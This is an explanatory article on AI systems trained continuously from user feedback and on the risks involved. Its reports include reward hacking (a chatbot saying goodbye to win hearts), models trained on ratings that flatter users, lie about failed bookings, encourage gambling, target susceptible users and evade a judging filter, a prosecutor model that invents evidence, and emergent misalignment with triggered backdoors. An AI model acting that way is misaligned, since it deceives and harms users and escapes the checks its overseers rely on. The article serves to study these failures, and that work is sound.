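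Cursor turns a user's reaction directly into a reward. At Meta, the reward came from a separate model trained to predict whether a response would get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give it enough to learn from. This inflates the predicted probabilities, as discarding non-clicks does for ads, but how two responses rank matters more here than the exact probability of a heart.

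In a test on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users had given those versions hearts. That is a strong result, but none of the ten had been trained to score well on the reward model. Such training can lead a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

The chatbot was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt it generated four responses, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. One reward model scored helpfulness, another safety, and a third the chance that a user would react with a heart, each on its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and setting the weight for hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to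 the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With a baseline of 0.1%, a 28% increase means 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase means 97 more, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though they assigned whole users to the versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. After a reasonable correction, the 28% increase would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

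The last column shows a reward hack in which the chatbot learned to say goodbye to get hearts. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. When users typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. They suggested rewarding hearts only for responses that also score well on helpfulness, but left that for later work.

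Meta's experiment was a batch run on stored data, which took one to two days on 256 chips, so the reward model was never trained on people's reactions to all the new goodbyes. A live loop like Cursor's would have collected those reactions, which seems to support the argument that feedback from real users prevents reward hacking. But a live loop that rewarded hearts alone might well have kept the version with the most obvious hack, because that version also received the most hearts. Users can't give a negative heart, and 99.9% of messages get no heart anyway, so the data can't be used to tell annoyed users from indifferent ones.

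### GitHub lets users judge finished models

GitHub added a feature much like Tab to Copilot in February 2025, but it trains the model without users' live reactions. GitHub says its engineers first trained on code changes that programmers had submitted for review. The resulting model was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary language model. Submitted changes show only the finished work, so they don't record the order in which someone typed it or the moments when it was best to leave the code alone. The engineers then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and trained on those. Later they added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading each suggestion against written criteria.

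GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests them offline, lets its own and Microsoft's engineers try them, and only then gives the best ones a small share of users' live requests. Acceptance rates from these live tests help GitHub decide which model to release. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the model from May.

Three updates came out that year, each compared with the model it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

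| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

GitHub's May and November updates had results much like Cursor's for Tab, which made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate, but GitHub didn't train on live reactions. The two products had different starting points and different users, so we can't tell from these figures which method works better. GitHub's results do show that an editor can be made to interrupt less without a two-hour loop. The clearer difference is speed, since GitHub took six months to find a successor to its May model, while Cursor could in principle respond to a complaint the same afternoon.

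Like A/B tests of recommenders, GitHub's live tests would favor a candidate model that got users to accept its suggestions through some trick. But such a trick has far fewer chances to appear among thirty candidates than in training that rewards millions of individual suggestions.

### After SpaceX bought Cursor

It isn't publicly known whether Cursor's live loop still runs. The latest confirmation came in the spring of 2026, when Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shipping a new version of the model "continuously every few hours". The company was then trying to shorten the cycle, but he expected to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks.

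Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor credits the model's improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and a new form of feedback. It doesn't mention live training. The new feedback targets single mistakes, such as a call to a nonexistent tool, that barely affect the reward for a task with hundreds of calls. The training program inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to behave without the hint as it does with it.

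SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), and combined Cursor's product and model teams with its own AI division. Cursor announced the sale without saying what would happen to live training. The editor has been called Grok Build since November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Both models seem to have stayed in service after the sale. ChangeRadar's *Cursor* (2026), a page that tracks prices, still listed Tab completions in September, and outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in Composer 2.5 on November 5. This doesn't show whether the models are still being updated, since a model can stay in service long after its developer stops updating it.

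Data from Cursor's users has also helped train a general-purpose model, Grok 4.6, in a more conventional way. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model received supplemental training on anonymized data from work done in Cursor, including data from as late as June 2026. SpaceXAI released the model under its own name on August 12. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the same sequence of training stages, and neither account suggests that the model's weights kept changing after release.

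Some reports made stronger claims about an earlier version, Grok 4.20, released as a public beta in February 2026. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the model is released to users, learns from their feedback and passes an A/B test before the next release. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, also claims weekly updates from real-world use. Neither provides a technical account from the developer, so it's unclear what "learning" involved. Users would have seen a weekly improvement whether the company retrained the weights on their reactions, ran ordinary training on other data, or just edited the model's instructions.

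Even if the reports are right, a weekly cycle is much slower than Cursor's and isn't continuous training as ad companies practice it. No general-purpose frontier model is reliably known to learn from its users within hours or a day, though a developer could be doing this without saying so.

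## Do language models trained on user approval learn to exploit users?

A language model can write flattery for a particular user, while a recommender can only show flattering videos that someone has already made. If a user's message shows that she hopes to hear that her business plan is brilliant, the model can say so and praise the part she is unsure about. Many users would rate some dishonest reply higher than an honest one, and whenever the model happens to produce such a reply, training on ratings makes it more likely to do so again.

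A chatbot can also be rewarded for manipulation sooner than a recommender can. If a recommender makes people easier to please, the benefit shows up only in later clicks, which a next-click model doesn't count. A chatbot can get a thumbs-up for the flattering message itself, so training can favor manipulation even if it counts only the reaction to the current reply. Composer's needless questions and Meta AI's goodbyes were fairly harmless results of training on users' reactions. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether such training can produce worse behavior.

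### Bad advice that earns good ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The training program treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The next round used new conversations with the updated model, much as a continuously trained service would.

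The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
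| Politics | Expresses a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

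The booking setting rewards lying because users can't see the tool's error message. They gave the model lower ratings when it admitted the failure and were pleased when it claimed to have made a booking. The advice setting is closest to Russell's argument about recommenders, because the model gets a better rating by changing what the user does. In the simulation, users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

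They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but it was so unstable that it produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks of conversation.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Many real people would object if a chatbot told them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable," meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful replies. Before each conversation, the model received a profile that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

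A simple example shows why training can favor this. Suppose gameable users give a harmful reply 9 points and a good one 5, while the others give a harmful reply 2 and a good one 7. If the probability that a user is gameable is v, a harmful reply changes the expected rating by

4v − 5(1 − v) = 9v − 5

This is positive only if v is above 5/9, or about 56%. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that knows nothing about the user gets the highest average rating by always giving the good reply. If the profile reliably identifies gameable users, the policy with the highest average rating is to harm them and treat everyone else well. This raises the average by only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points, so a developer watching it would hardly notice.

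The clue that identifies gameable users can be unrelated to gullibility. In one test, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

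When both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the model had to work out a user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. With equal numbers in each group, 79% of the harmful conversations were with gameable users, which is above the 56% threshold in the example. If the model behaved the same way in a population with 2% gameable users, that share would fall to 7%, and harmful replies would lower the average rating. Exploiting a very small group therefore depends on good clues about who belongs to it, and a chatbot that stores notes about its users may have plenty of these clues.

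Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of the users were gameable, the difference disappeared. The test questions don't include the user profiles that trigger the harmful behavior.

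### What safety data and a judging model changed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to every round of training. This data consists of pairs of replies in which people preferred the safer one. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only slightly. Benchmark scores did improve, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

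The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering led the model to replace false claims that failed bookings had succeeded with subtler attempts to cast doubt on the trip, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see the tool's error message, and the judge's instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these replies through. With the obvious lies removed, training reinforced the evasions that users liked and the judge didn't recognize.

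Filtering with a judge that recognizes most harmful replies can also fail. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output, but training on these borderline cases still made the model consistently harmful. Each round of training can move the model a little further in the direction that users reward.

The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would have missed most of these cases.

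### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

A company may train a model to win customers without caring whether those customers like the chatbot. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The audience, 20 characters all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages, and the model trained on the one most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

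El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, while the increases in bad behavior are relative to the untrained model's rate. The sales figures combine results from different training methods, and the election figures combine results from different methods and models. The table compares success and misconduct within the same model, and includes only models trained with text feedback.

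| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
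| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged every pitch three times, and its results for the untrained model varied between runs by more than this increase. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49. In one of them, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts, however, won more readers while containing less disinformation.

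El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 5.7%. Competition for an audience can make a model less honest, but the effect varies with the audience and the model. Most of the absolute changes are small.

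### A prosecutor that invents evidence

The clearest 2026 result comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model much harder on a single goal. The experiment used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. A model playing the prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor had made up.

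The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters raised a stubborn juror's belief from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised the belief to 96%, and the number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also invented claims more often after training against the stubborn juror than against one who started at 50%.

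Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 trials and found that misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely linked to large changes in belief. Several legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also linked to large changes. The reward treated dishonest and legitimate tactics alike, so training could reinforce whichever kind the model found first.

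The prosecutor may not always have recognized that its invented claims were false. Wei and colleagues showed models from different stages of training the same invented claims and asked whether the claims were true. Models from later stages accepted more of them, even though the claims invented late in training were easier to recognize as false. Models also made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor. Some inventions therefore looked like deception and others like a failure to keep track of the evidence, but both kinds would mislead a user.

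The best remedy combined written guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest or coercive tactics. Training the model to recognize invented claims didn't reliably make it more honest. Penalties are easier to apply in these trials than in ordinary conversation, where there is no complete list of the facts a chatbot may use.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from training. In its experiment, a customer-service agent can save its company money by denying customers refunds or other benefits they are owed. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. Training with rewards that favored the company didn't increase lying by more than chance would explain, while training for honesty clearly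 reduced it. This conflicts less with the prosecutor experiment than it seems to, because the customer-service test focuses on lies about facts the model has shown it knows, whereas some of the prosecutor's inventions were mistakes. But it shows that a commercial reward doesn't make every model lie more.

### Would real users teach the same lessons?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the update flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. It also reports that users in an A/B test had seemed to like the new version. The update was a periodic release rather than a product of continuous training.

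Simulated users are much cruder than real ones. In the therapy experiment, the researchers decided which simulated users would reward bad advice and wrote the instructions that made them do it. The result shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness, but not how many people have that weakness. Real users can also check a claim, come back angry or stop using the product. El and Zou acknowledge that people's outside knowledge might reduce fabrication, and suggest testing this with real feedback.

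Limited evidence from real people suggests that simulation isn't completely misleading. El and Zou asked people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in the simulation. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The study didn't test how they would react after buying a product and learning that a claim was false, for example if a smartwatch case that one trained model described as silicone turned out to be made of something else. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

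Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulated users rated every conversation, while only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day, 2% of them with susceptible users, and 0.1% of conversations were rated, it would get about 20 ratings a day from susceptible users. Learning to target them would probably take much longer than in the simulation, unless they rate more often than other users or the developer trains a reward model to predict the missing ratings.

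The training method could matter too. Training on only the highest- and lowest-rated sixteenths of conversations can give a small group a lot of influence. If the program ranks all conversations together and the susceptible 2% give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. But Williams and colleagues got similar results in early tests with a method that only imitates the best conversations, and the prosecutor experiment used a third method, so KTO is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Harmful behavior also rose in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the customer-service result shows that the effect isn't universal, and the models that became manipulative were far smaller than today's leading ones.

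A more objective reward would leave less room for flattery. A reward based on the quality of an agent's edits, like part of Composer's, is harder to earn through flattery because praising the user doesn't fix broken code, though hidden bugs can still go undetected. In the booking setting, the developer could ignore the user's rating and reward only confirmed reservations, so the lie would earn no reward. The model could still avoid a low reward by talking the user out of the trip if the developer excluded conversations without a booking attempt from training, much as discarding broken tool calls gave Composer a way to avoid failures.

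A reservation system can confirm a booking within seconds, but advice about drinking or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad, and the developer may never learn the outcome. A developer who wants to train on such conversations within hours can use little except the user's reaction or another model's judgment, and the model in the therapy experiment learned to get around both.

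## How far does one update spread in a ranking model and in a language model?

When a model trains on one user's reaction, its predictions for other users may change too. In a ranking model, much of the change is limited to predictions about the users and items that produced it. A language model uses most of the same weights for every subject, so training it on therapy conversations or bug fixes can change its answers on any other subject.

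### Shared features and shared weights

The spread of an update is easy to calculate for Google's 2013 ad model, which adds up one weight for each feature present. Suppose the model trains on an example x with outcome y and predicted probability p. At a learning rate of η, its log odds for any other example x′ change by

η(y − p)(x · x′)

The product x · x′ multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry and adds up the results. If a feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is the number of features the two examples share. Suppose every ad has five features, η is 0.05, and a user clicks an ad with a predicted click rate of 2%:

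| Ad scored after the click | Features shared | Change in log odds | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ad | 5 | +0.245 | 2.5% |
| Another yarn ad | 2 | +0.098 | 2.2% |
| A sofa ad | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |

The prediction for the sofa ad stays exactly the same, no matter how large the step is. In practice, most pairs of ads share some features, such as the user's country, but only a few of the model's billions.

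In a neural network, the log odds f depend on the input through several layers, but a similar formula holds for small steps. If ℓ(x) is the loss on the training example, then f(x′) changes by approximately

−η ∇f(x′) · ∇ℓ(x)

Here ∇ℓ(x) lists how fast the loss on x grows with each weight, and ∇f(x′) lists how fast the prediction for x′ grows with each weight. In the linear model, both lists are almost all zeros, and for unrelated ads the nonzero entries don't overlap. In a dense network, almost every weight affects the output on both examples, so the products of matching entries add up to zero only if the positive and negative ones happen to cancel.

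The sum can still be tiny. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. But the gradients of related texts are not random directions, and thousands of steps in a similar direction can add up to a large effect.

Most modern ranking models have both sparse and dense parameters. In a minimal example, the model has one dense weight a, each video has a single-number embedding b, and the log odds of a click are a × b. If a is 1 and two videos have embeddings of 0.5 and −0.5, the model predicts click rates of 62.2% and 37.8%. After a user clicks the first video, one update at a learning rate of 0.1 raises that video's embedding to 0.538 and a to 1.019. The first prediction rises to 63.4%, and the second falls to 37.5% even though the second video's embedding hasn't changed.

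If the live service receives only the new embedding and keeps the old value of a, the second prediction stays at 37.8%. Monolith works this way between its daily transfers of the dense parameters. A minute of training can therefore change live predictions only for requests that use one of the changed embeddings, which makes frequent updates safer as well as smaller.

The protection is incomplete, because some embeddings are as widely used as dense weights. Liu and colleagues describe a ByteDance model with about 1,000 embedding tables of very different sizes. If one of them holds a row for each country, a bad update to a large country's row would affect millions of people.

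Language models also have embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word, but the same few tens of thousands of pieces appear in texts on every subject. Almost all the other weights are dense. Even a model like Composer, which uses only about 3% of its parameters for any one token, uses those same parameters for many different subjects.

Sharing weights is also useful, because a language model that learns a better way to explain one bug may explain other bugs better. When a recommender gives each video its own embedding, an update to one video's embedding doesn't train the others, so the recommender has a cold-start problem in which each new video begins without a useful embedding.

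### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data destroys abilities a network already had. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured it in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact. When training could change every weight, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89%.

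The score fell by 71% with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't guarantee a local update. LoRA's added weights affect every input, so a change made for one fact can alter all the others.

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but it also reduces learning. In a second set of runs with a simpler optimizer, Lin and colleagues trained all the weights and varied the learning rate between runs. Both scores below range from 0 to 1.

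| Learning rate | New facts | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 (too low to have an effect) | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model knew few of the NaturalQuestions answers to begin with, so the 89% fall is relative to a low starting score. But the same runs also made the model worse at predicting the solutions to math problems.

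### Memory slots that work like embeddings

Lin and colleagues reduced the performance loss on NaturalQuestions to 11%, while the model learned at least as much, by giving it something like a recommender's embedding table. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a learned list of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the model does four lookups, each finding the 32 slots whose keys best match the current text, and combines the contents of those slots.

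Training only the slots that the model looks up was not enough to prevent forgetting. Some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, so a wide range of texts uses them, much as many requests use a country's embedding. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots by a score from document search:

(share of this batch's lookups) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is how many of them use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 1% of the lookups for a new fact, but all 1,000 background batches use it. Its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0. Another slot receives only 0.1% of the lookups, but just nine background batches use it, so its score is 0.001 × log(100.1), or 0.0046. Training changes the second slot and leaves the first unchanged.

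For each fact, the program updated the 500 slots with the highest scores, about half a million numbers. Individual facts were spread over roughly 100 to 500 slots, and changing as few as 25 was enough for the model to answer some of the questions. The method also caused less forgetting when the model was trained on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, though it then required updating 10,000 slots per step.

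The comparison used a different optimizer for sparse memory than for the other two methods. With the same optimizer for all three, sparse memory still caused less forgetting, but the gap was smaller. The base model also had to be pretrained with the memory in place. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports similar results from adding memory layers to models after pretraining. Sparse updates caused little forgetting, while training all the weights severely damaged performance on math problems.

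Both studies mainly concern facts, which a developer can also supply in the model's context. At Cursor and Meta, live feedback instead changed habits, such as how often the model interrupts or asks a question. A habit may not be stored in a few slots of its own. If the model has to interrupt less in every programming language, a very local update would work poorly, and a broad one could disturb other behavior. Lin and colleagues list learning to code better from experience as a goal for future work.

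### Why training on a model's own attempts forgets less

The choice of training data can also limit forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating correct answers from another source. Others learned by reinforcement learning from their own attempts, with a reward only for success. The researchers then tested all the copies on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge and programming.

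At the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their old scores almost unchanged, while those trained by imitation lost much more. Shenfeld and colleagues show these benchmark results as curves, but they give exact figures for a related test of how much training changed the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation.

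They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, one form of it is

KL = Σ q · log(q / p)

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10%, and a wrong answer 30%. If training reinforces the model's own correct attempts, it ideally ends with the first answer at 86% and the second at 14%, keeping their original 6:1 ratio. Training the model to imitate a dataset that always uses the second answer moves them to 0% and 100%. Both resulting models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.36 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

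Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training converges on the always-successful policy closest to the original one. Their experiments also support this explanation. A small image classifier that imitated the closest correct answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation itself does not cause the forgetting. Penalizing wrong answers had little effect on forgetting, which depended instead on whether the training examples came from the model's own current behavior.

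A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in the image classifier. In the classifier, measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, which predicted forgetting slightly better. The results fit the earlier formula for a dense network, in which the direction of a step matters as well as its size, so a small step can harm an old task while a large one does no harm if it is at right angles to everything the task needs.

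The number of changed weights can also be misleading because of rounding. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this, in their own runs, to the 16-bit format of the stored weights, which rounds small changes away. With 32-bit weights, the model performed equally well and the changes were no longer sparse. Rounding may also explain why the files Cursor sends between checkpoints are small, so their size is not evidence that its updates affect only a few situations.

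These results are encouraging for live training, since Cursor uses almost entirely on-policy data. But the experiments trained each small model on one task and then stopped. A service that updates several times a day starts each update from the previous one, so small changes can add up to a model far from the original. Staying close to old behavior also protects skills better than it protects honesty. The prosecutor model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and it still ended up inventing six times as much evidence.

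### Losing the ability to learn

Networks that train for a very long time can have the opposite problem, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image classification and reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new problems, until they did no better than a shallow network, one with hardly any layers.

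A service could mistake loss of plasticity for concept drift, because both make the model's predictions worse on new data. Training a fresh copy on recent data would distinguish the two. If the copy does much better, that suggests the old model has stopped learning well. Ranking companies run this test incidentally when they train a new architecture from scratch on historical data. It would be very expensive for a large language model. The networks Dohare and colleagues studied were not large language models, and it is unknown how soon the problem would affect one.

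### Insecure code and advice on everything else

Narrow training can also change a language model's behavior in situations unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code that had a security flaw and came with no comment or warning.

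The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims or values its developers had not intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

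Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so coding examples alone were not responsible. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't produce it either. In the most informative comparison, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for a class on security. This model didn't become broadly misaligned either. They infer that the apparent intention behind an answer matters more than its content. The same code can change a model's weights in different ways depending on the request before it.

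The effect also occurred with training data that contained no code. In one test, models learned to continue lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to be evil. The lists often included numbers such as 666. The trained models then gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the format of a computer program. A standard test in plain conversation can therefore underestimate the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request.

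Removing suspicious examples may not make training data safe. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write number sequences, then removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations. Training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. A program can check a recommender's data for missing values or strange click rates, but no comparable check exists for this kind of fault.

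Stopping training early was not a simple solution, because it would also lose some of the intended learning. When Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps, models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their general conduct after about 40 steps, but skill at the coding task continued to improve after that. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other learning schedules and found none that gave clearly better conduct for the same training loss. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activity in partly the same directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which resembles the overlap of gradients in the formula for dense networks. However, the damage was much greater on some questions than on others.

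Every answer in the datasets for these experiments was bad, and language models had written most of the datasets. Live feedback mixes good and bad answers, and a company is unlikely to keep thousands of examples of deliberate sabotage. But a milder version could arise if Composer were rewarded for fixes that hide errors, because it would then be training on flawed code that users had accepted as help. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to cheat on rewards also became broadly misaligned. No one has published a test for the effect in a product trained on live feedback.

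A click model trained on 6,000 false clicks would also make mistakes, mainly about the sellers involved and others with similar features. Changes to its dense parameters might make it slightly misjudge unrelated ads too. But it can only output click probabilities, which limits what can go wrong.

### Recommenders built like language models

Some new recommenders are closer to language models because they generate a recommendation as a sequence of codes instead of scoring a list of candidates. The codes, called semantic IDs, come from a video's content and from which videos people watch together. Two cooking videos may have the same first code and differ only in later ones. What the model learns from one, whether right or wrong, can therefore affect how it recommends the other, even if the second was uploaded a minute ago.

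*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at YouTube, which started from a version of Google's Gemini language model. The neural network holds 90% of PLUM's parameters, compared with 0.4% in YouTube's best earlier retrieval model, where almost all the rest are embeddings. By this section's measure, PLUM is much more like a chatbot than like Monolith.

YouTube nevertheless keeps training the model on new user behavior, about 250 million examples a day. He et al. don't report how often the live service receives new weights. The engineers mix recent data with older data, a common protection against forgetting. In an earlier training stage, half the examples were video descriptions and half were viewing histories. During that stage, the engineers used standard text benchmarks to monitor how much general language ability the model was losing.

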